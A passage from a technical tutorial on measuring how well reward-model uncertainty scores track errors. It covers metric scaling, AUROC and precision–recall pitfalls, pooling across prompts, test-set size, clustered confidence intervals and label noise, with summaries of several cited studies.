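Every column has the same judgments and uncertainty scores, and the AUROC is always 0.62. Yet depending on the column, a researcher could report either that the model is most certain where its error is largest or that its uncertainty tracks its error quite well.

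Both calculations would be arithmetically correct, but which one to use depends on the units of the gold margins. If they are log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the first column is the right one, and the large gaps at the bottom are real overconfidence. If the gold model's units are arbitrary, some scaling is necessary. Least squares picks the constant that minimizes the average squared gap, so it also removes overconfidence and shrinks the margins further when the model makes many mistakes. A report should state the constant and how the researchers chose it, preferably using a separate set of pairs. A correlation that changes sign under another reasonable choice is cause for concern.

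Differences in scale between ensemble members cause a similar problem. If the members rank all answers in the same order and their margins differ only by a constant factor, the spread of their margins is proportional to the margin itself, so it is highest where the model is most confident. In the example, this spread would have an AUROC of 0.38 for detecting wrong judgments but a correlation of +0.35 with the unscaled gap. Dividing each member's margins by their standard deviation before computing the spread avoids this problem.

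### Absolute and signed gaps

An uncertainty score has no sign, so it is natural to compare it with |d|. This tests whether the model's margin is far off in either direction, but someone choosing answers by their scores cares more about overrated answers than underrated ones.

The signed gap separates the two. Its sign is meaningful only if the order of the two answers is not arbitrary, so both margins take the answer the reward model scores higher and subtract the other answer's score from its score. A positive gap then means the model has overrated that answer relative to the other.

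These gaps are positive on average even for a model with no bias. Suppose two equally good answers receive scores with independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher score is too high by 0.56 on average, and the margin is too large by 1.13, because the higher score tends to have the more positive error. This excess grows in proportion to the size of the errors, so a good uncertainty score should correlate with the signed gap too.

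If uncertainty correlates with the absolute gap |d| but not with the signed gap, high uncertainty may mostly mark good answers that the reward model scores too low. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward would then lower their scores further.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports the correlations of −0.05 and −0.70 given earlier, which are between disagreement and the gold reward itself, not the gap to it. A negative correlation means that disagreement tends to be higher on bad answers. This is useful, but it doesn't show that disagreement tracks error, because the model may have scored those answers correctly.

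### Pooling prompts

Suppose half the prompts in a test set are maths problems and half are casual chat. The model's uncertainty and its gap to the gold reward are both higher on every maths pair than on any chat pair, but within each half the two are unrelated. The Spearman correlation is 0.75 and Kendall's is 0.5 over the whole set, but both are 0 within any one prompt.

The pooled correlation is the right one for deciding which prompts to send to human reviewers. In best-of-n, all the candidates answer the same prompt, so knowing that the prompt is hard doesn't help to choose among them. For that use, the correlation should be computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. This requires several gold-scored answers per prompt. A correlation from four or five answers is very noisy, but the average over hundreds of prompts is not. Confidence intervals should come from resampling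 whole prompts, because pairs that share a prompt, or even an answer, are not independent.

### Gleave and Irving's experiment

Gleave and Irving made the first careful measurement of this kind on language reward models, and much of the later caution about ensembles stems from it. They used reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters and human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, 92,858 of them for training.

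They first tested the ensemble on active learning, in which the model chooses which comparisons people should label. If ensemble spread marks what the model has yet to learn, labelling the comparisons with the most spread should teach it more than labelling random ones. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for one of them, up to 4,096 labels in total. One version chose the comparison with the highest variance among the members' probabilities. Another chose the comparison with a probability closest to 0.5, and a third picked a random ensemble member and chose the comparison with the highest reward predicted by that member. Over five training runs, none of the three produced a significantly more accurate model than random choice did.

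This could have happened for several reasons. The spread might be a poor guide to error, the rule for choosing comparisons might be bad, or all comparisons might be about equally informative. To test the spread directly, Gleave and Irving trained the ensemble on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn from their oracle (the model trained on all the human data). The error on a pair was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the oracle's probability q and the ensemble's probability p, which in one direction is

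$$\mathrm{KL}=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If the oracle gives a probability of 0.70, the error is 0.03 when the ensemble gives 0.80 and 0.34 when it gives 0.30. The measure compares probabilities, so it needs no correction for offsets or units. It also counts a correct judgment with the wrong probability as an error.

The Spearman correlation between this error and the variance of the members' probabilities was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. The correlation was modestly higher for larger models. Training each member on a different random half of the data seemed to help slightly, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The average predictions were well calibrated, and their calibration improved with more data and larger models.

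Gleave and Irving say that uncertainty explains at most 13% of the variance in model error, which is 0.36 squared. Because this is a Spearman correlation, the 13% is a share of the variance in ranks and doesn't measure how much of the error's size uncertainty explains. They attribute most of active learning's failure to the weak uncertainty estimates, partly because an earlier study had succeeded with the same selection rule in simulated robotics and Atari games. They acknowledge that random sampling may be hard to beat in a task as narrow as summarization. Choosing from a fixed pool may also understate the benefit of active learning, since newly written pairs of summaries could be more informative.

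### How high can the correlation go?

Even perfect uncertainty estimates don't produce a correlation of 1. If a model correctly estimates that its error has a standard deviation of 2, the actual error will still sometimes be close to zero, because the standard deviation describes the typical size of the error, not its size on a particular pair.

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, work out the ceiling for one case. Let V be the stated variance on a pair and E the actual error. If errors are normally distributed with exactly the stated variance, then E² = VZ², where Z is a standard normal variable independent of V. Since Z² has a mean of 1 and Z⁴ has a mean of 3,

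$$\mathrm{Cov}(V,E^2)=\mathrm{Var}(V),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(E^2)=3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)+2\,\mathrm{E}[V]^2$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation. If c is the coefficient of variation of V, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean, the result is

$$\mathrm{corr}(V,E^2)=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2+3c^2}}$$

| c | Highest Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 |
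| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| Very large | 0.58 |

If the stated variance is nearly the same on every pair, even a perfect model has a low correlation, because there is little to rank. Errors with heavier tails lower the maximum correlation further, from 0.45 for normal errors to 0.30 for Laplace errors at c = 1.

This ceiling on the Pearson correlation between variance and squared error doesn't apply to Spearman's, which depends on the whole distribution of V and not just on c. Suppose the stated variance is almost 0 on half the pairs and 1 on the rest, so c is 1. The Pearson ceiling is then 0.45, but a perfect model's Spearman correlation is 0.87 because nearly all the large errors fall on the pairs with variance 1. If V is instead lognormal with the same c, a perfect model's Spearman correlation is only 0.40.

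Gleave and Irving's 0.36 is therefore hard to interpret alone. It would be poor if the ceiling were 0.87 and close to the best possible if it were 0.40. (Their KL errors are not normally distributed either, so neither figure is the exact ceiling for their experiment.)

A simulation can estimate the ceiling for any test set. For each pair, the tester draws a simulated error from a normal distribution with the stated standard deviation. The tester then computes the Spearman correlation, across all pairs, between the stated standard deviations and the sizes of the simulated errors. Repeating this a thousand times shows what correlation perfect estimates would have achieved on the same pairs, including the effect of ties and sample size. The tester can then report the measured correlation next to the simulated one.

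Small ensembles also lower the ceiling, because a variance computed from a few members is a noisy estimate. If the members' predictions are normally distributed and c is 1, the Pearson ceiling falls from 0.45 to 0.26 with 3 members and to 0.43 with 42. Much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 in Gleave and Irving's results may therefore reflect a better estimate of the same spread. On this rough calculation, going beyond 42 members would raise the ceiling by only about 0.02, although Gleave and Irving suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough.

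A plot avoids some of these problems. The tester sorts the pairs by uncertainty, divides them into ten equal groups and plots the average |d| in each. If errors are normal and the stated standard deviations are right, the average |d| is 0.80 times the standard deviation in every group. The plot also shows patterns that a single correlation misses. In the middle column of the scaling example, the correlation is positive (0.20), but the group with the lowest uncertainty has the largest average gap.

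### POETS and molecule design

Menet and colleagues used their ceiling to check an ensemble of language models that design molecules. POETS has no separate reward model. It trains several policies, as small adapters on one shared network, and works out the reward that each policy implies. A policy π trained to maximize a reward while staying close to a reference policy π_ref implies

$$r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+\text{constant}$$

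for each answer a, where β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. The constant is unknown but the same for all answers to a prompt, so the researchers subtract the average reward of a group of answers. This solves the offset problem in the same way as a margin does.

The paper then compares the variance of these centered rewards across the ensemble with the squared error of their mean, measured against a gold reward from the program that scores the molecules. The Pearson correlation was 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47 on three design tasks, which the paper describes as near-optimal calibration because the upper limit is 0.577.

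The correlations are high for an ensemble with so many shared parameters, but they don't establish calibration. Dividing every predicted variance by 100 would leave them unchanged, even though the predicted standard deviations would then be ten times too small. Comparing the average squared error with the average variance would reveal this. The limit of 0.577 is the ceiling for a very large c. A correlation of 0.47 is at the ceiling if c is 1.14 and below it if c is larger. If the calculation pooled molecules from a whole training run, part of the correlation could also come from variance and error both shrinking over time.

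Molecule design also differs from human preferences in that the scoring program is the objective, so the gold reward has no errors of its own.

### Error on the least uncertain half

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure the size of errors against annotated ratings instead of a gold model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward models predict the rating of a single answer, so the predictions and labels already share a scale and a zero point. For each method, they measure the prediction error on the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty. Their own method, UARM, predicts several quantiles of the rating and uses the width of an interval between them as the uncertainty score.

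The table gives results on UltraFeedback. R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the ratings, so the first two columns determine the third.

| Answers selected | Mean squared error | R² | Variance of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 1.48 | 0.56 | 3.39 |
| Least uncertain half, deep ensemble | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.29 |
| Least uncertain half, UARM | 0.38 | 0.79 | 1.86 |

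The ensemble's error was 68% lower on its chosen half than on a random half, but the ratings in the chosen half also varied 62% less. Similar ratings are easier to predict, so most of the reduction in error could come from selecting answers with ordinary ratings. UARM's advantage is more convincing because its error was lower on more varied answers.

Each method also makes its own predictions, so a lower error may reflect better predictions as well as better uncertainty estimates. Calculating the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and absolute error over all the answers, using the same predictions for every method, would separate the two.

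### Errors that a gold model hides

Most preference datasets have no such ratings, and most studies use a gold model. The gap is then the difference between two models' scores, which equals the reward model's error only if the gold model is right.

Suppose the reward model's error on a margin consists of a part that the gold model shares, s, and a part of its own, e. The gold model's error is s plus a part of its own, f. Then

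$$d=(\text{true margin}+s+e)-(\text{true margin}+s+f)=e-f$$

The shared error cancels out of the gap, and the gold model's own mistakes are counted as the reward model's errors. If s, e and f are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the gap and the true error is only 0.5.

For example, both models might score long answers too highly. On a pair where the shorter answer is better by 1, both might score the longer one higher by 2. The gap is then 0, although the reward model is off by 3. An ensemble that correctly reported high uncertainty on this pair would score worse on the test, because there would seem to be no error, and one whose members all shared the bias would score better.

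Shared errors are likely when the two models learned from similar data or see the same limited information. Banerjee and colleagues took their gold reward from FsfairX-LLaMA3, a larger public reward model. The training data for both models came from an overlapping group of researchers, so the models probably learned from similar labels, and greater size doesn't remove a bias in the labels. As an example of missing information, Geoffrey Irving tells Filan in the interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that good summaries often contain facts that are not in the article, such as a currency conversion or the meaning of a technical term. Two models that judge a summary only against the article could make the same mistake about such additions.

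Gleave and Irving avoided hidden errors by drawing the training labels from the oracle, which made the oracle right by definition. But these artificial labels contain only patterns a reward model can learn. Real raters may respond to things that no such model captures, and the experiment can't show whether ensemble spread would reveal the resulting errors.

When the labels come from people, the best check is to have experts judge a sample of pairs or to compare the sample with an answer key. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the reward model makes 40 wrong judgments at a confidence of 0.95. If a realistic gold model also preferred the wrong answer on 30 of them, the gap would understate the error on three quarters of the model's most confident mistakes. A few hundred trusted labels on confident pairs would be enough to estimate that share, and a study that reports a correlation with a gold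 reward should also report the share.

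## How the make-up and size of the test set change the scores

The number of casual chats, maths problems and near-ties in a test set can change a metric even when the reward model stays the same, often by changing how many wrong judgments the sample contains.

In ordinary classification, the base rate is the share of positive labels, such as the share of emails that are spam. For pairs of answers, that share depends only on which answer the file lists first, so the base rate that matters is the reward model's error rate. The error rate depends on the model as well as the data, so two reward models of different accuracy have different base rates on the same test set.

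### Halving the number of errors

Suppose a tester removes half of the wrong judgments from every group in the example with 1,000 pairs and keeps all the right ones. The remaining 840 pairs include 160 errors, and accuracy in the five groups rises to 0.71, 0.75, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.89.

| Metric | 320 errors | 160 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ECE | 0.070 | 0.078 |
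| Average confidence minus accuracy | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Risk in the most confident group | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Share of wrong judgments in the least confident group | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| AURC (groups weighted by size) | 0.257 | 0.146 |
| AUGRC (from the formula) | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Brier score | 0.217 | 0.158 |
| *RewardUQ* ranking score, α = 0.2 | 0.219 | 0.283 |
| Spearman with the gold-reward gap (least-squares scaling) | 0.51 | 0.72 |

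AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one wrong and one right judgment, in which the wrong judgment is more uncertain. Halving the wrong judgments in every group halves both the total number of pairs and the number in which the wrong judgment is more uncertain, so AUROC stays the same.

ECE also hardly changes, but this is a coincidence. On the first test set, the model is overconfident or exactly calibrated in every group. On the second, it is underconfident in four groups and overconfident only in the top one, by 0.06. The best temperature falls from about 1.8 to about 1.0, so a developer who applied the temperature fitted on the first test set would make the model's confidence much too low on the second.

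Most of the other rows improve although the uncertainty score is no better at finding mistakes. For example, the Brier score falls from 0.217 to 0.158, but a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy would score 0.154 on the second set, which is better than the model. On the first set, the model was slightly better than the constant. The rank correlation rises because the second set has fewer wrong judgments. With this scaling, the gap shrinks as confidence rises among right judgments but grows among wrong ones.

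A tester who knows the ROC curve can calculate what flagging would achieve at another error rate. If it catches a share t of the wrong judgments and a share f of the right ones, and ε is the error rate, then

$$\text{share of flagged pairs that are wrong}=\frac{\varepsilon t}{\varepsilon t+(1-\varepsilon) f}$$

Flagging the least confident group selects 28% of the wrong judgments and 16% of the right ones. At these rates, the formula gives the share of flagged judgments that are wrong as 0.45 when the overall error rate is 0.32 and 0.29 when it is 0.19, as in the table. At an error rate of 0.05 the share is 0.08, so reviewers would have to check about 12 flagged pairs to find one mistake.

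### When AUROC does change

This calculation and the stability of AUROC both depend on the assumption that wrong judgments have the same distribution of uncertainty scores at both error rates, and that right judgments do too. The assumption held in the example because the tester removed the same fraction of errors from every group. The improved model in the AUROC section violated it by correcting only low-confidence mistakes, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

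If several types of error are compared with the same set of correct judgments, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by that type's share of the errors. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) provide data for this calculation in *The Detectability Gap*. They asked language models each factual question three times and used disagreement between the answers as the uncertainty score. They separated errors in which most of the answers agreed ("ghosts") from errors in which the answers varied ("flickering").

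| Model, on TriviaQA | AUROC, ghosts | AUROC, flickering | Share of ghosts | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.51 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.61 |
| Dream | 0.51 | 0.88 | 30% | 0.77 |

Disagreement detects each type of error at least as well in LLaDA as in Dream, but Dream's overall AUROC is much higher because fewer of its errors are ghosts. Darshan and colleagues warn that the contrast between the types is partly circular, since agreement defines both the types and the score. When they repeated the test with two measures of variation that don't reuse the definition, flickering errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.08 to 0.29.

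Similarly, if a test set contains more errors that all members of a reward model ensemble share, the spread of their scores will have a lower AUROC.

### Precision–recall curves

Some researchers prefer precision–recall curves when errors are rare. Recall is the share of wrong judgments that the developer flagged, and precision is the share of flagged judgments that are wrong.

| Confidence of flagged pairs | Recall | Precision with 320 errors | Precision with 160 errors |
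|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.55–0.65 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.55–0.75 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.55–0.85 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| All flagged | 1 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The area under the precision-recall curve, computed here by averaging the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall, is 0.40 with 320 errors and 0.25 with 160. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) explains that the chance level equals the share of positive cases, here the errors, so a random score would have an area of about 0.32 or 0.19. Subtracting the chance level or dividing by it does not make the two areas comparable. With fewer errors, the excess over chance falls from 0.08 to 0.06, but the ratio to chance rises from 1.25 to 1.32.

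The area also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If a program counts right judgments as positive, the area in the original example is 0.75 and the chance level is 0.68. AUROC is 0.62 either way, provided the program also reverses the score.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that the precision–recall area is better whenever positives are rare. For error detection, their formulas become

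$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\mathrm{E}\big[f(u)\big],\qquad \mathrm{AUPRC}=1-(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{f(u)}{q(u)}\right]$$

Here AUPRC is the precision–recall area, f(u) is the share of right judgments with an uncertainty score above u, q(u) is the share of all pairs with a score above u, and the average runs over the scores of the wrong judgments. Dividing by q(u) gives much more weight to the top of the ranking. Moving a wrong judgment from second place to first raises the precision at that judgment from 0.5 to 1. Moving the 45th wrong judgment from place 101 to place 100 raises the precision there only from 0.446 to 0.450. Both swaps improve AUROC by the same amount.

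This weighting favors groups in which positives are common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% positives and repeatedly chose the score changes that most improved one of the metrics. When they optimized the precision–recall area, the group with more positives benefited more, and in one version of the experiment AUROC fell in the other group. Errors are common in maths pairs, so a developer who picks an uncertainty score by this metric may similarly get one that sorts maths pairs well and chat pairs badly.

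If there is a good reason to focus on the top of the ranking, such as a small budget for human review, precision at the number of pairs reviewers can check is easier to interpret than the area under the precision–recall curve. *Resolving power* (2023) points out that measured precision–recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare, which is when people most often recommend them.

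### The pooling trap

Suppose a test set has 500 chat pairs and 500 maths pairs, and the reward model misjudges 10% of the chat pairs and 40% of the maths pairs. An uncertainty score that is 1 on every maths pair and 0 on every chat pair can't separate right from wrong judgments within either category, so its AUROC is 0.50 in both. Its AUROC on the whole test set is 0.70, because maths has 200 of the 250 errors but only half of the pairs.

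Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two contributions:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where λ is the share of comparisons between a wrong and a right judgment in which both come from the same category. In the example, λ is 0.44. The AUROC between categories is 0.86, because 90,000 of the 105,000 comparisons across categories match an error in maths with a right judgment in chat. The formula gives 0.44 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.86 = 0.70.

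The pooled value depends on the mix of categories. With nine chat pairs for every maths pair, it would fall to 0.62. Pooling can also make a good uncertainty score look poor. Suppose another score ranks every wrong judgment above every right one within each category, but gives every chat pair a higher value than any maths pair. Its AUROC is 1 in each category but only 0.52 when the tester pools them in equal numbers.

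The same formula applies to prompts, where λ is usually very small. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well token probabilities predict whether a language model's answer is correct, using five models and three sets of maths and science questions. The score was the average gap between the most likely and the twentieth most likely next token. Its AUROC was 0.80 across all pooled answers, but only 0.58 between answers to the same question. About 99% of the pooled comparisons were between answers to different questions.

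Bulut reproduced a claim that a model's internal state after four tokens predicts whether its attempt at a maths problem will succeed. The AUROC was 0.85 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.50 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.53) among attempts at the same problem. On a larger public collection of 192,315 solutions, predicting each attempt's success using only the success rate of *other* attempts at the same problem gave a pooled AUROC of 0.87. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that, for AI agents, a predictor using only task difficulty had an AUROC of 0.95 pooled across tasks and exactly 0.50 within tasks.

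These studies predict the success of single answers, but the same arithmetic applies to judgments on pairs. The gap between pooled and within-question figures varies, so it has to be measured for each score and dataset. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), the two figures were close for all three detectors on one dataset, but on another, one detector did noticeably worse within questions.

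A score can also detect unusual text but be poor at detecting errors. LeVine and colleagues used their reward model's two scores for a pair to detect whether the answers had been translated out of English, with an AUROC of 0.73. The reward model's error rate was 28% on English pairs and 34% on pairs with translated answers. With equal numbers of each, a perfect detector of translated answers would have an AUROC of only 0.54 for detecting the reward model's errors.

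### Reporting by category and within prompts

A report should give the error rate, the number of errors and the AUROC for each category, together with their average. It can also include the pooled AUROC if the developer will use one threshold for all categories. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) puts its pooled results in an appendix for this reason. It notes that difficulty has less effect on the differences between two methods on the same pool, because part of its contribution cancels.

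ECE needs the same breakdown, since overconfidence on maths can cancel underconfidence on chat.

If the test set has several pairs per prompt, the tester can compute an AUROC within each prompt and average them, as with rank correlations. Prompts whose judgments are all right or all wrong drop out, because AUROC compares right judgments with wrong ones. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question remained. The average AUROC was 0.62 when every question counted equally and 0.58 when every comparison did, which gives more weight to questions with many correct and many incorrect answers.

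Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, which makes λ zero. The tester can still check whether the uncertainty score improves on a prompt-only baseline. One way is to predict errors from the prompt's category, length and similar features, then add the uncertainty score and see whether AUROC rises on new prompts. Bulut applied this method to early signs of success in reasoning. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the gain was −0.05 to 0.17, so the experiment could not establish whether there was a benefit.

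If the tester also wants to compute a within-prompt AUROC, the baseline should not use the error rate of the *other* pairs on the same prompt as a pair's uncertainty. That rate is lower when the left-out judgment is wrong than when it is right, so the baseline would rank every right judgment as more uncertain than every wrong one on the same prompt, giving a within-prompt AUROC of exactly 0.

### Benchmarks made of hard pairs

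Benchmark builders often discard easy pairs so that good models don't all score close to 100%. This helps rank models by accuracy, but it can distort measurements of uncertainty in ways that depend on how they choose the pairs.

| Pairs kept from the example | Error rate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The two least confident groups | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.025 |
| All wrong judgments, half of the right ones in each group | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.225 |

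In the second row, the builder has kept only pairs that look close. The model's confidence varies little among them, so it barely separates right from wrong judgments, and AUROC drops almost to chance. In the third row, the builder has discarded many pairs because models get them right. AUROC changes little, but the model looks extremely overconfident. Its confidence on each remaining pair is no higher than before, but the builder has removed many of the correct judgments that justified it.

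If the builder recorded the sampling rates, a tester could undo the third kind of selection by counting each remaining right judgment twice. But the builder usually filters with some other model, so nobody knows the rates for the model under test. In the extreme case, a benchmark might contain only pairs that one reward model misjudged. That model would have an error rate of 100% on the benchmark, and its AUROC would be undefined because there would be no right judgments to compare with the wrong ones.

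Hard pairs can also cause a different kind of error, such as preferring a wrong answer for its elaborate style, which lowered the AUROC of the commercial judge that Li and colleagues tested. A benchmark with many such pairs is useful for finding confident mistakes, but the ECE and selective risk measured on it don't describe performance on ordinary requests. To measure that, the tester needs a random sample of the prompts and answers that the model will judge. Even this sample can go out of date, because optimizing a policy changes the answers.

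### How many pairs a test needs

In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC. With A for the AUROC, W wrong judgments and R right ones, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(W-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right)+(R-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{WR}$$

The table applies it to an AUROC of 0.62.

| Pairs | Error rate | Wrong judgments | Standard error |
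|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 320 | 0.019 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 64 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 32 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.043 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 250 | 0.019 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. With 100 pairs it runs from 0.50 to 0.74, so the test can't distinguish the example's uncertainty score from a random one. When errors are rare, precision depends much more on the number of errors than on the total number of pairs. A more accurate reward model therefore needs a larger test set.

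*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors for false answers by small language models, using 200 questions per model. Each model answered only 5 to 12 questions correctly, so correct answers were the rare class, and the 95% intervals for AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. For one model, the best of four detectors had an AUROC of 0.84 and the worst 0.69, but the study could not establish that the best one was really better.

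Reporting by category makes each estimate less precise. If the 1,000 pairs fall into five equal categories with the same error rate, each category's AUROC has a standard error of 0.044. The average of the five has a standard error of 0.019, about the same as the pooled value. Unlike AUROC, ECE also tends to be higher in small categories, because noise in small bins pushes it upwards.

### Resampling by prompt

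The formula treats all judgments as independent, but judgments of pairs that share a prompt usually aren't. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs. If a reward model gives the worst answer the highest score, that one mistake makes three of the six judgments wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to adjust the standard error of an average score for such groups, or clusters. For the error rate, with e equal to 1 for a wrong judgment and 0 for a right one, the adjusted value is approximately

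$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{prompts}}\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{in prompt}}(e_i-\bar e)\Big)^2}$$

If errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, their deviations from the average add up before squaring, and the standard error grows. If all six judgments on a prompt were always right or wrong together, the standard error would be 2.4 times the usual one. Miller found a ratio of 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and ratios of 1.88 and 1.10 on two other tests.

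AUROC is not a simple average, so its confidence interval is easier to get by resampling than from a formula. The tester draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the pairs for each prompt drawn, and recomputes the AUROC. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the 95% confidence interval. Drawing the prompts separately within each category keeps the mix of categories fixed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, also resamples whole clusters in this way.

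For a precise overall error rate, adding prompts helps more than labelling more pairs per prompt. Miller considers questions whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with independent attempts at each question. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts lower the variance of the average score by a third, four lower it by half, and no number of attempts can lower it by more than two thirds. By the same calculation, 400 labels spread over 400 prompts give half the variance of 400 labels spread over 100 prompts. But a within-prompt AUROC needs several pairs per prompt, so a test set may need many prompts with one pair and fewer with several.

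### Comparing two uncertainty scores

To compare two uncertainty scores, the tester should compute both AUROCs on each resample and record the difference. Hard and easy prompts affect both scores, so much of the noise cancels. If the two standard errors are SE₁ and SE₂ and the estimates have a correlation of r across resamples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

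In the AUROC section, margin alone reached 0.62, and margin with ensemble spread reached 0.65. If a tester measured the two on separate sets of 1,000 independent pairs, the 95% interval for the gain would be 0.03 ± 0.05. If the tester used the same 1,000 pairs for both and the two AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would be 0.03 ± 0.02, which excludes zero. Two scores can therefore differ reliably even if their separate confidence intervals overlap. With the same correlation, the tester would need about 1,300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03, and about 12,000 for a gain of 0.01. Both requirements would be higher if the test set had several pairs per prompt.

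Comparing more uncertainty scores raises the chance of finding a false difference between them. Five scores make ten pairwise comparisons. If all five were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered method to any number of models and adds a correction for multiple comparisons.

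*evalci* offers Holm's procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one misses its threshold. The library applies the correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might not have planned to report.

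## How mistakes in the ground-truth labels change the scores

Every metric so far relies on labels that identify the better answer in each pair, and some of those labels are wrong because experts misread answers or answer keys contain errors. The effect on the scores depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many. In the example's 1,000 pairs, 100 wrong labels scattered at random make the reward model look somewhat worse than it is, while 20 wrong labels that all fall on its most confident errors make it look much better.

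### Random mistakes

Suppose a share η of the labels are wrong, and a mistake is equally likely on every pair. A right judgment then looks wrong with probability η, and a wrong one looks right with the same probability. If the true accuracy in a group is a, the observed accuracy is on average

$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta = a(1-2\eta)+\eta$$

With η = 0.1, the accuracies in the five groups fall from 0.55 to 0.54, 0.60 to 0.58, 0.70 to 0.66, 0.75 to 0.70, and 0.80 to 0.74.

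| Metric | Correct labels | 10% wrong at random |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.32 | 0.356 |
| ECE | 0.070 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Risk in the most confident group | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| AURC | 0.257 | 0.305 |
| Brier score | 0.217 | 0.240 |

Random mistakes in the labels move every observed accuracy towards 0.5, so an overconfident model looks more overconfident than it is. A developer who fitted a temperature to these labels would get about 2.4 instead of 1.8 and lower the model's confidence too far.

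An underconfident model, by contrast, can look better than it is. A model with confidences of 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74 would have an ECE of 0 on the noisy labels and 0.036 against the truth. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.036 on the noisy labels and 0 against the truth, so it would wrongly rank below the underconfident model on the noisy test. A reward model trained on labels with the same random mistakes tends to learn these lower confidences, and a test on labels from the same source can't detect the underconfidence.

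Selective risk follows the same formula. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the true risk among accepted pairs is r, the measured risk averages r(1 − 2η) + η. This equals η when r is 0, so no uncertainty score can bring the expected measured risk below η. With 10% of labels wrong, a developer who needs to certify a risk below 0.10 would have to reject even a perfect reward model.

When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of their calibration labels and kept the target at 0.10, the true risk fell to 0.053. The formula also explains this drop, because a measured risk of 0.10 corresponds to a true risk of (0.10 − 0.05)/0.90, or 0.056.

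### Why AUROC moves towards 0.5

AUROC compares a judgment labelled wrong with one labelled right. Let α be the share of judgments labelled wrong that are really right, and β the share of those labelled right that are really wrong. If label mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, there are three kinds of comparison:

- Both labels are correct, or neither judgment is what its label indicates. The wrong judgment is more uncertain with probability A, the true AUROC, in the first case. In the second case the roles are swapped and the probability is 1 − A.
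- Both judgments are really right, so the comparison is a coin toss.
- Both judgments are really wrong, which is a coin toss too.

Weighting these probabilities by how often each comparison occurs gives

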